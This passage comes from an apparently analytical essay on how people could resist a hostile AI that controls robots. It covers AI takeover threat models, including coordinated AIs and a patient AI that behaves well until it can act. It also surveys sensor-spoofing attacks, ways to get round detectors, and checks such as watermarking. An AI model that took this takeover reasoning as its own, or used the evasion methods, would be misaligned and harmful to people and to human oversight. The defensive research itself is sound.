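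Karnofsky avoids that problem by assuming only human-level ability, but his essay also assumes that the AIs coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and he openly leaves the reasons for later. In the 2025 interview he guessed that many of the AIs' difficulties would lie in coordinating across different companies. Kraus adds that billions of capable AI agents may exist before any superintelligence does, and that people may need only imperfect control over them to prevent widespread collusion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of them well enough. So the number of copies in Karnofsky's scenario favours the machines only if most of them take the same side.

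### Long plans in a noisy world

A takeover would have many steps, and any of them could go wrong, but a superintelligence could correct its course when one did. If a plan has twenty steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works only about 36% of the time. If the system gets a second try at every step that fails, each step works 99.75% of the time and the plan about 95% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Kraus, argue that a superintelligence would also "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty".

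An AI can try again only if people didn't react to its first attempt. If an attempt to copy the weights sets off an alarm, the operator may cut the network line. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for a secret plan than for ordinary engineering. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to succeed together. If the AI waits, people also carry out most of the twenty steps for it, but its developer may retrain or replace it first.

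### A system that still needs repairs

An AI that destroyed the people who make its chips would eventually run out of chips. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a milestone that would remove this dependence, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks it is plausibly five to ten years away. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of reaching it within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

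Lee points to the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and books remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He also doubts that robots will soon match human hands or work as long as they do without repairs. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. She expects companies to train AIs on this practical knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and she expects more general AIs to work out the rest by trial and error.

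If Lee is right, a system trying to survive would have reason to avoid an open war for decades. That doesn't make it safe, because Karnofsky's patient AI would also behave well while it waited. It might also need people's labour without needing their consent. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people, with cameras on their heads and an AI giving instructions through earpieces, could keep an AI population going. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, since someone has to be on site when machinery needs a person, for example at a mine in Chile. He hopes people wouldn't accept this.

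The need for repairs restrains an AI system only if its goals extend far into the future. If the warehouse AI's only goal is to get tonight's shipments out, it doesn't need a chip factory, and it could still lock the doors.

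## Fooling the machine's sensors

Before the warehouse AI can lock a door in somebody's way, it has to find that person in its camera images. Geist's argument that hiding can keep pace with searching was about submarines and missile launchers, but researchers have tested much the same idea on cars, consumer drones and a military robot.

People can jam a sensor with noise or spoof it with a false signal. They can also exploit mistakes in the software that interprets its data. A camera may take a sharp picture of a cardboard box with two people under it, and the software may fail to detect the people. A better camera could reject some false signals, but it wouldn't help here, because the picture was accurate.

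### LiDAR and radar

LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, and driverless cars depend on it heavily. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor fires pulses at preset angles and times each reflection. If a pulse comes back after a time *t*, the surface is at a distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. A basic LiDAR accepts any pulse of the right kind of light, so a false one that arrives after 100 nanoseconds adds a point 15 metres away, where there may be only air. Enough of these points look like a wall. Flooding the sensor with pulses, which is closer to jamming than to spoofing, scrambles the true readings and makes real objects vanish from the 3D picture.

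*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that began about 110 metres away, on a car moving at up to 60 km/h. Earlier teams had tried such attacks only at walking pace or slower, and from at most 15 metres away. A person drove the car along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. A roadside device found the LiDAR on the car's roof, kept a laser pointed at it and flooded it with pulses.

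The team then measured how often detection software missed the pedestrian. They tested an ordinary recent LiDAR and one with pulse fingerprinting, which accepts only echoes whose timing matches the sensor's own pulses. The table compares misses during attacks at 60 km/h with misses when there was no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary LiDAR, attacked | Ordinary LiDAR, no attack | Fingerprinting LiDAR, attacked | Fingerprinting LiDAR, no attack |
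|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, even if it reacts instantly. With the ordinary LiDAR, the attack hid the pedestrian almost every time down to that distance. The result for the LiDAR with fingerprinting is harder to interpret, because between 20 and 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the attack. The attack therefore had no visible effect at the distance that matters most. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in the attack's success mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so didn't fire.

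The attackers needed a straight, flat road and had to know the sensor's height. To get past the fingerprinting, they also had to know when the sensor scans each direction. Adding a false object requires knowing the whole scan pattern, which is harder with the many recent LiDARs that vary their timing at random. Makers introduced fingerprinting and random timing to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Makers can't strengthen the fingerprint indefinitely, because more pulses mean more laser power, which could injure people's eyes.

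Because a person was driving, these runs could show only that the sensor lost the pedestrian. To see how a self-driving vehicle would react, the team attacked a small one running Autoware, an open-source driving program, at much lower speeds. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable mock car, though it had stopped seven metres short of the car when there was no attack. At 15 km/h, a false wall stopped the vehicle and kept it stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The false wall is more useful for defeating a vehicle, because one that can't detect people keeps moving.

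The test vehicle relied on one LiDAR to detect objects. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how such attacks lead to a crash, which requires that LiDAR dominate the car's sensor fusion, that the false signal continue without long gaps, and that the hidden object be close. Sato and colleagues think driverless cars rely on LiDAR enough for this to be a real danger, but they acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. They also say it shouldn't be hard to detect the scrambled patch that their attack leaves in the 3D picture. A car that detected it could slow down. The team's follow-up paper, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers both carrying out the attack and detecting it.

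*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) manipulated a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference instead of lasers. Wires and circuits can act as unintended antennas, so a signal may enter a sensor without passing through its lens. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used laser spoofing against the software that works out where a self-driving car is by matching its 3D picture to its surroundings. A car fooled this way may detect every obstacle correctly and still drift out of its lane.

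Radar uses radio waves instead of light. Many car radars raise their frequency steadily, by *S* hertz every second. An echo from distance *d* arrives after 2*d*/*c* seconds, where *c* is the speed of light, and by then the radar's own frequency has risen by *f* = 2*dS*/*c*. The radar calculates the distance from *f*, so an attacker who can imitate the sweep can make an object appear at the wrong distance by sending a false echo with the wrong frequency. Miura and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a distance attack on this kind of radar with a low-cost replica. In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu showed at the hacker conference DEF CON that interference could make a Tesla's sensors report false distances or miss an obstacle. I would not rely on either demonstration for a moving vehicle, because neither comes close to the LiDAR trials in speed or range.

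### Cameras

Many camera drones can follow a person at a steady distance. The tracking software draws a box around the person in each picture, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same height. For a person of height *H* at distance *d*, the height of the box is proportional to *H*/*d*. If something shrinks the box to a fraction *s* of its proper height, the drone flies forward until the box has grown back, at a distance of *sd*. For example, if the box is half its proper height, a drone 12 metres away moves in to 6 metres.

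In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used printed umbrellas to fool a drone's software. When a person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the software locks onto a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The camera records the umbrella accurately, but the software misreads the image.

The team designed its patterns against tracking models that it knew in full. One design uses a cascade of shapes to make the software lock onto smaller and smaller parts of the pattern as the drone comes closer. In trials of this design, a researcher carried the drone forward by hand, instead of flying it, until the box that the software drew around its target returned to its original size. The drone ended up within half a metre of the umbrella every time.

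Commercial drones were a harder test, because the team had no inside knowledge of their software. It flew three models ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (net-gun range) | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (collision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 8 of 10 |

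Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and its pattern looks like a standing person. The cascade design was very successful against familiar software but transferred poorly to other tracking models. Ten flights is also a small sample, and six successes out of ten would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the tracker.

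Software that looks for suspicious tracking did badly once the team designed patterns to evade it. One defence, PercepGuard, raised the alarm on 61% of the original attacks but only 3% of the redesigned ones. Another, VOGUES, still detected 52% of the redesigned attacks, but it also raised the alarm on 66% of ordinary umbrellas, so an owner would probably switch it off.

In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) steered drones by manipulating what their cameras saw. They attacked optical flow, a method that lets a drone hold its position by tracking the ground below. If the ground appears to slide backwards, the software registers this as forward drift and moves the drone back to compensate. The method relies on the ground being still, so when an attacker moves the pattern on the ground, the drone follows it. The attack worked on two consumer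 drones and required direct knowledge of how the algorithm measures motion.

Davidson and colleagues also proposed a defence based on a method called RANSAC. It picks a few points from the picture at random, works out the motion they imply, and repeats this until it finds the motion that most other points agree with. It then ignores the points that disagree, such as those in a small moving patch. But if the false pattern fills most of the picture, RANSAC will choose the false motion.

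Attackers can also give a camera a false signal by shining light into the lens. Xie and colleagues take six metres as the working range of one such attack, which projects light into the paired cameras that some drones use to avoid obstacles. Few people can get that close to a drone that is tracking them, which is one reason the team wanted to pull the drone nearer.

### Satellite navigation

A GPS receiver works out its position from how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. For each satellite *i*, it measures a distance *ρᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *ce*, where *x* is the receiver's position, *sᵢ* is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *e* is the error of the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of *x* and the clock error *e* make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a signal's arrival time changes the measured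 distance by 300 metres.

Civil GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated, as WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) points out. They are also extremely faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Transmitting noise leaves a drone's receiver without a position, while a convincing imitation of the GPS signal gives it a wrong position without any sign of the error to the drone's controls.

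In June 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested an imitation GPS signal on a small helicopter drone, the Hornet Mini. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Drone Hack* that the signal, sent from half a mile away, made the drone's GPS receiver report that it was rising straight up. The drone's controller flew it down in response. The attack works like the constant sensor error that makes a robot stop short of its target, except that the error grows and the drone sinks at the same rate as the attacker increases it.

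Live Science's *Drones Vulnerable to GPS Takeover, Test Shows* reported that the equipment cost only about $1,000 to build. But the drone's maker took part in the project, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the result as the takeover of an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) later used a simplified model of how a drone responds to work out how an attacker might steer one after capturing it.

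Iran may have used spoofing to capture a drone before the Texas test. In December 2011 it acquired a CIA surveillance drone almost undamaged, and Iranian engineers claimed to have brought it down this way. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* treats that claim as unproven and calls the Texas test the first unequivocal demonstration.

A false position can also distort readings from sensors that nobody has touched. A spinning LiDAR takes perhaps a tenth of a second per scan, and a car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in that time, so the software uses the car's estimated motion to line up the points. Feng and colleagues report that a spoofed trajectory can disrupt this correction, making the car miss or misplace objects. They add that the receiver's method of tracking signals and the data from other sensors limit how much an attacker can influence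 the position.

GPS spoofing doesn't help the worker locked in the warehouse. Satellite signals hardly penetrate a large building, so indoor robots navigate by other means. Spoofing matters mainly for outdoor drones and vehicles that have little else to navigate by.

### Motion sensors

Drones and phones sense their own movement with tiny masses on springs, etched into a chip. Sound can shake these masses, and the movement grows by a factor of about 1/|1 − (*f*/*f₀*)²|, where *f* is the frequency of the sound and *f₀* is the natural frequency of the spring. At 99% of the natural frequency, the factor is about 50. Friction limits this growth, but a modest sound can still overwhelm the real reading.

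Son and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 kinds of gyroscope, which measure rotation, and found seven that sound could disturb. They then attacked two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other kept flying. They had to know each gyroscope's natural frequency, which they found by testing the part beforehand.

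That drone's sensor produced noise rather than a reading the attackers had chosen. In *WALNUT*, Trippel and colleagues (2017) controlled the output of a phone's accelerometer with sound from the phone's own speaker. Either attack would be hard to use on a robot across a room, mainly because of the distance. Sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, so a speaker that works from ten centimetres would need 10,000 times the power to work from ten metres. Manufacturers can also make these attacks harder by mounting the circuit board so that less vibration reaches the sensor.

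### A fir tree and a ring of stones

The cheapest success used almost no equipment. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot to detect people, with a group of US Marines walking around to provide examples. Then they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected from about 300 metres away.

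All eight people who tried to reach the robot undetected succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, and two shuffled along under a cardboard box, giggling. One stripped the branches from a fir tree and walked up disguised as the tree. A human sentry would have spotted the box at once, but the robot's software had learned to recognise people walking and had never been shown a person doing any of these things.

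As with the umbrella, the robot misread a true signal, but the Marines found the weakness without a computer. However, they had spent six days watching the engineers train the robot, and its software didn't change during the test. The same tricks might well have failed after another day of training on somersaults and boxes.

More capable software can have similar blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could beat the program. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

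Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The program receives the exact position of every stone, so there were no sensors to spoof. It still had a weakness that a person could exploit, even though its play was superhuman on average.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences protected the program against known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

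### Rehearsal

The Go result doesn't prove that people can always find a way to defeat an AI system, because the attack depended on practice. The attacking program found the ring by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and Pelrine then studied what it had found. Each later attack needed another round of practice against the improved version. People facing a hostile system for the first time would have no such practice, and they might not get a second chance if they lost.

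The attacker had two advantages in nearly every experiment here. The target was a fixed product that kept making the same mistake, and the attacker could practise on it or on something similar. FlyTrap measured how much this familiarity helped. Its average score, which reflects how often a pattern shrank the box enough, was 54% for people and places used in designing the patterns and 34% for a new person in a new place.

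People can sometimes prepare a defence against a machine they can't examine. The umbrella that worked on three commercial drones, for example, was designed using a publicly available tracking model. The warehouse operator can also take one of its forty robots aside and find out what confuses it, which the locked-in worker can't do.

A system that can change its own software might remove the weakness after people first try to exploit it, or at least the form of it they used. The Go defences suggest that removing it completely would take several rounds and might never succeed. Between rounds, people would need access to the latest version of the system to find the next weakness, and a hostile system would have strong reason to deny them that access.

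How a machine responds to suspect sensor readings matters as much as whether it detects the attack. Sato and colleagues recommend that a car slow down when its LiDAR readings look wrong. Anyone who can jam the sensors of a robot built that way can make it halt. But if a hostile AI controls the software that decides when to slow down, it can keep the robot running at full speed, and a blinded robot at that speed is more dangerous to a nearby worker than one that can see.

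The evidence also comes almost entirely from tests. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid robots and knew of no major public attack on one. They found that researchers usually test a defence against one kind of attack at a time, and seldom against attacks on several sensors at once. In the warehouse, the worker under the box would have to get past the ceiling cameras, the sensors on the robots and the switches on the doors, all of which feed the same computer.

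## How a machine can check its own sensors

Suppose the locked-in worker replaces one ceiling camera's picture with a recording of an empty aisle. The warehouse AI can't spot the recording by examining it, because the aisle is usually empty. But the AI can send one of its forty robots down that aisle, and if the robot doesn't appear in the picture, the AI can detect that something is wrong.

A system that controls both sensors and actuators can run experiments like this. It acts, predicts what its sensors should show, and compares the prediction with the readings. The AI still has to interpret the result, because the picture would also stay empty if the robot had a flat battery and never set off. The AI needs a second source of information, such as the robot's wheel sensor, to tell the two explanations apart.

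Most research on such checks is about protecting machines from criminals. The same mathematics applies when the machine is hostile and a person sends it false signals to escape from it.

### Outvoting false readings

Suppose the warehouse's cold store has five thermometers and the air is at 4°C. Three of them work properly and read 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. Somebody has taken over the other two and can make them show anything. If both show 30, the average of the five rises to 14.4, but the median, the middle reading, is 4.1. If both show −30, the median is 3.9. Two false readings can't push the median outside the range of the three true ones.

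The method fails if three of the five thermometers are false. Suppose those three show 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2°C while the two good ones show 4.0 and 4.1°C. A store at 9°C with two false thermometers could produce the same five readings, so even with more computing power, the machine couldn't tell the two cases apart from the readings alone.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) establishes how many corrupted sensors a linear system without noise can tolerate. The system's state is a list of numbers *x*, such as a robot's position and speed. The state changes by a fixed rule, *x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), and the sensors report *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*), where the error *e* is zero for every uncorrupted sensor and can be any size for a corrupted one. The state is observable if error-free readings over time fit only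 one state. The paper proves that a system can always recover its state despite *q* corrupted sensors if, and only if, the state stays observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed.

The factor of two arises because an attacker can make two different states look the same. Suppose states *a* and *b* give the same readings on all but 2*q* sensors, and those 2*q* sensors are divided into two halves. If the true state is *a*, an attacker who controls the first half can make it read as it would in *b*. If the true state is *b*, an attacker who controls the second half can make it read as it would in *a*. Both cases produce the same full set of readings, so no method can determine which state is real. When an attacker controls at least half of all the sensors, removing 2*q* of them leaves none, so corrupting half is always enough to hide the true state, provided the false readings are consistent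 with one another.

Sometimes far fewer false sensors are enough to stop a machine from working out which readings are true. A robot might coast along an aisle with two position sensors and three speed sensors. The speed readings show how far the robot has moved but not where it started. If one position sensor is wrong by a metre, the robot's software can detect that the two disagree but can't tell which is right, because all three speed readings fit either position.

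Control of the motors helps here. Suppose that instead of letting the robot coast, a local controller drives it towards its charging point, more slowly the closer it gets. A robot two metres away now moves twice as fast as one a metre away, so its speed gives information about its position. All five sensors then help to establish the position, and the system can tolerate two false ones, the maximum possible. Fawzi and colleagues show that a suitable local controller can nearly always raise the tolerance to this maximum. However, they assume that the local controller gets clean readings through a direct wire. The method protects a central computer that receives its reports over a vulnerable radio link, but it doesn't protect a robot if someone has falsified the readings used to steer it.

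The best possible decoder looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but finding that set is NP-hard. Even working out how many corrupted sensors a given system can tolerate may require testing every combination of sensors. A much faster method minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For the five thermometers, this gives the median. In other systems, it may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the slow method.

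A more intelligent controller can't get around the limit. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any controller can keep the system stable despite false readings, it is also possible to work out the system's state despite them. But they assume that the true state could be anything. An AI that knows how quickly a cold store warms up can reject the readings of three thermometers that jump to 200°C together, so the attacker has to make the false readings plausible. Noise in real sensors helps the attacker, because a false reading that is off by a few tenths of a degree looks like ordinary error.

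The number of sensors can also overstate how secure a machine is. In this mathematics, a corrupted cable is as bad as a corrupted sensor. If somebody controls the cable that five thermometers share, the five give no more protection than one.

### Switching the signal off

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back. They can't verify a reflection by asking for a shared secret, because the object only reflects the signal. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) point out in *Sampling Race* that the sensor doesn't know in advance what the reply should be, and that the attacker also receives whatever it transmits.

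In 2015 Shoukry and colleagues proposed PyCRA, a method for detecting fake echoes sent to a sensor. The sensor briefly stops transmitting at random moments. Real objects then return no echo, so if the receiver still picks up a signal, somebody else is sending it. A careful attacker will stop too, but can't react until the pause has begun, so PyCRA looks for the attacker's signal during that short delay.

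*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes trials of PyCRA involving magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and eavesdropping on radio tags. PyCRA detected attacks on the encoders, and in some cases the system could keep working during them. However, each test briefly silences the sensor, which can't take measurements until the test ends. A robot moving at two metres a second covers only two centimetres during a ten-millisecond silence, but the silences must be frequent to catch a brief attack.

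Shin and colleagues then defeated PyCRA in theory and on a real medical drop counter, which monitors an intravenous drip. They needed only a cheap microcontroller and a couple of crude electrical parts. The attack works because a digital receiver measures the incoming signal only at intervals. If the attacker's circuit measures more often, it can detect the silence and stop transmitting before the receiver's next measurement, so the leftover signal never gets into the data. A faster receiver would restore the protection until someone built a faster attack circuit. Shin and colleagues concluded that, as of 2016, no robust defence worked across different active sensors.

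### A secret wobble

The silence test works only on sensors that transmit a signal. Watermarking, the other kind of active test, uses the machine's actuators, so it can check passive sensors such as thermometers and cameras.

*Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) traces researchers' interest in physical watermarking to Stuxnet and to replay attacks. In a replay attack, someone records the sensors while a plant runs steadily, then plays the recording back while driving the machinery until it breaks. Because the recorded readings are real, they have the right averages and amount of noise, so an ordinary detector accepts them.

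Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, re-examine a remedy that Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009. Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*, develop the same idea of adding a secret random signal to the control input. In its simplest form the test has four steps:

1. The controller draws a secret random number *w* and adds it to the motor command.
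2. It uses a model of the machine to predict the next reading as if *w* were zero.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, which leaves a remainder *r*.
4. After many rounds, it multiplies each *r* by its own *w* and takes the average.

If the readings are live, each remainder is *r* = *bw* + noise, where *w* is the wobble and *b* is the motor's effect on the sensor. The average of *rw* then settles near *bσ*², where *σ* is the typical size of the wobble. A recording contains an earlier day's wobble, which is unrelated to today's, so the average settles near zero.

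The wobble makes the robot less precise, but a smaller wobble takes longer to detect in the noise. If its effect on the reading is a tenth of the usual noise, the controller needs about 900 readings to separate the two cases by three standard deviations. At ten readings a second, that takes a minute and a half, and the worker in the warehouse might reach the fire door sooner. Doubling the wobble cuts the time to about 22 seconds.

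In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues calculate the best trade-off between detection and control and extend the method to systems whose parameters are unknown, such as a robot carrying a shelf of unknown weight. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) builds the secret signal from the controller's own estimate of the state, delayed by a random time. It applies this to a temperature-control example and claims only that the approach "holds promise" of better detection and control than the usual kind of watermark.

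POWER's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports tests of watermarking on automatic generation control, which matches an electricity grid's supply to demand, and on the electronics that connect small generators to the grid. Engineers can describe such equipment with a manageable set of equations. It is much harder to predict what a robot's camera should show in an aisle where people and other robots are moving, and prediction errors add noise.

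The wobble also has to stay secret, because an attacker who can read the motor commands and has a good model of the machine can add the right response to the false readings. An attacker who alters the live readings by adding something to them doesn't need to know the wobble, because those readings already contain the response. For example, if a thermometer always reads five degrees too high, its reading still rises and falls with the cooler, so the average of *rw* is unchanged.

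### Where the checks fail

A set of sensors protects a machine only if the same trick doesn't fool them all. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of five sensors. If the chances are independent, the attacker fools at least three of them less than 1% of the time. If all five share one weakness, the chance is 10%. For example, identical gyroscopes respond to sound at about the same frequency, and two GPS receivers on one roof pick up the same false signal.

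Sensors of different kinds avoid much of this problem, and software can compare their readings. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a monitor can flag a conflict if a drone's camera suggests that it has suddenly sped up but its motion sensors register no acceleration. The drone can then ignore the suspect sensor and switch to a safe fallback. The monitor must allow for noise and differences in timing. On a robot moving at two metres a second, a camera picture that is 50 milliseconds older than the LiDAR scan puts the same shelf ten centimetres out of place. The monitor has to accept mismatches of that size, so it will also miss a false reading that is off by the same amount. Feng and colleagues add that tampering with a robot's clock can put its sensors out of step without any change to the sensors themselves.

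A false reading can also start within that allowance and drift further from the truth. Suppose a car's software corrects its position estimate by moving it a fraction *g* of the way towards each GPS reading and a fraction *l* of the way towards each LiDAR reading. It discards any reading more than a distance *h* from the estimate, so a sudden GPS error larger than *h* has no effect. If a false shift *S* in the GPS readings grows slowly instead, it moves the estimate off by a distance *E* until the GPS and LiDAR corrections balance, at *g*(*S* − *E*) = *lE*. The software keeps accepting the GPS as long as *S* − *E* is no more than *h*, so *E* can reach *gh*/*l*.

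With *h* at one metre and equal weights, the attacker can move the estimate by at most a metre. On a stretch of road with few landmarks, the software might give the LiDAR half the weight of the GPS, which raises the limit to two metres. The true error could grow beyond that, because once the estimate is more than a metre off, the correct LiDAR readings fail the test and the software discards them.

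FusionRipper, an attack on driverless cars that Shen and colleagues published in 2020, exploits moments like this. The attacker first keeps the GPS error small and watches how the car moves. When the car starts to follow the false position, its fusion software is relying heavily on GPS, so the attacker quickly increases the error. The attacker must therefore keep the moving car in view, which many people who might want to stop a driverless car could not do.

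No check on the sensors will help if people have changed the conditions the sensors measure. If the worker props the cold-store door open with a pallet, all five thermometers correctly read 9°C, so they agree with each other and respond to the cooler's wobble. A real pallet across an aisle can block a robot just as a false wall can, and it passes every test of whether it is there. People on site can therefore influence a machine with perfect sensors, as long as they can alter something it responds to.

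The machine may also misread accurate data, as the DARPA robot did with the cardboard box. A different kind of sensor might help, since a scale in the floor would register the weight of the two Marines under the box. But if the camera shows nobody and the scale shows 150 kilograms, the software has to decide which reading to use. Feng and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this decision by disturbing one kind of sensor and leaving the others plausible. They also see a risk in robots whose models interpret language as well as images, because a false sign could affect what the robot detects and how it reasons about its task.

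### Faking an event and hiding one

A person can deceive a machine by making it detect something that isn't there, or by keeping it from detecting something that is. The difficulty of each depends on how many sensors must detect something before the system acts. If it acts when at least *k* out of *n* sensors report a person, faking a person requires *k* false reports, and hiding a real one requires blocking *n* − *k* + 1 sensors so that fewer than *k* can report. The table shows these numbers for five sensors that all cover the same spot.

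| Reports needed before the system acts | Sensors to deceive to fake a person | Sensors to deceive to hide a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With *n* sensors, the number a worker must fool to stay hidden and the number the worker must fool to send a robot to the wrong place always add up to *n* + 1. Changing how many reports the AI needs before it acts therefore makes one deception harder and the other easier, and making both harder requires more sensors. An AI trying to trap somebody would probably act on a single report, because it loses little if one robot makes a wasted trip. The worker would then have to fool every sensor in the area to stay hidden, but only one to send a robot to the wrong place.

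Moving machinery helps the AI more against fakes than against concealment. A false report includes a location that a robot can check. If the LiDAR reports a wall but a robot creeps forward through that spot and meets no resistance, the wall isn't there. A well-hidden person gives the AI no location to check, so it has to search the whole building. Cruder concealment, such as a dead camera or a scrambled patch in a LiDAR picture, does show the AI where to send the robot.

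People could try to produce false reports faster than the AI can check them. If each check takes a robot two minutes, forty robots can check twenty reports a minute. The AI could ignore a sensor that keeps raising false alarms, but then a person could walk past it unnoticed. It could also station a robot there permanently, which would solve the problem but leave one fewer robot for other checks. An attacker might occupy the whole fleet by fooling many sensors, but will gain little if they can fool only one.

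### Attackers who know about the check

Some machines on sale already contain such checks, including the LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues designed their attack to account for the fingerprint and still hid the pedestrian at longer distances. Xie and colleagues' redesigned umbrellas got past PercepGuard, the software check on drone tracking. Each result concerns a single sensor or tracker, so neither shows how a full set of different sensors would have performed.

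There is less published evidence on whole machines. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici's *SoK* lists several defences against sensor attacks on humanoid robots, including fusion checks and the tests for stale data that a replay attack has to beat. It scores the security of three real robots, Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit, at between 39.9% and 79.5%. The scores come from matching 39 known attacks against 35 defences and cover the whole robot, from its hardware to its conversations with people. They measure how complete the protection is, so a robot with a high score could still fail against a team that had studied its sensors.

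Commercial makers also have a reason to keep their checks lenient. Suppose a robot compares its sensors ten times a second, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm. One robot would then stop needlessly about every 28 hours, and a fleet of forty would have a false stop about every 42 minutes. An operator who loses money at each stop will ask for a looser threshold, which makes false signals harder to detect. A hostile AI that was more willing to accept delays could tighten the threshold again, and it wouldn't have to stop a robot at every alarm. It could slow that robot down and send another to check.

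## Using force against robots and drones

People can stop a robot by breaking its wheels, even if its sensor checks are perfect. They don't need to deceive it or know how its software compares sensor readings. But they have to reach the robot and hit it, and if the system controls many machines, they have to do this many times.

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and it is indirect because people still direct most of the machines there. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, though both armies use drones that recognise targets or navigate with AI. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still fly by hand until the last stretch, when a neural network steers the drone to its target. The ordinary Shahed, a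 long-range drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, flies to coordinates somebody entered before launch. The war therefore provides good evidence about destroying drones, but much less about fighting one that watches its attackers and changes its plan.

The main methods break different parts of the closed loop.

| Method | What it breaks | Targets at a time | What could protect the machine |
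|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, net or interceptor drone | Usually the actuators | One | Speed, swerving, numbers |
| Radio jamming | The link to a pilot or central computer | Every machine in range on the same frequencies | A cable, or enough computing power on board |
| Laser | Sensors, then the body and electronics | One | Fog, numbers |
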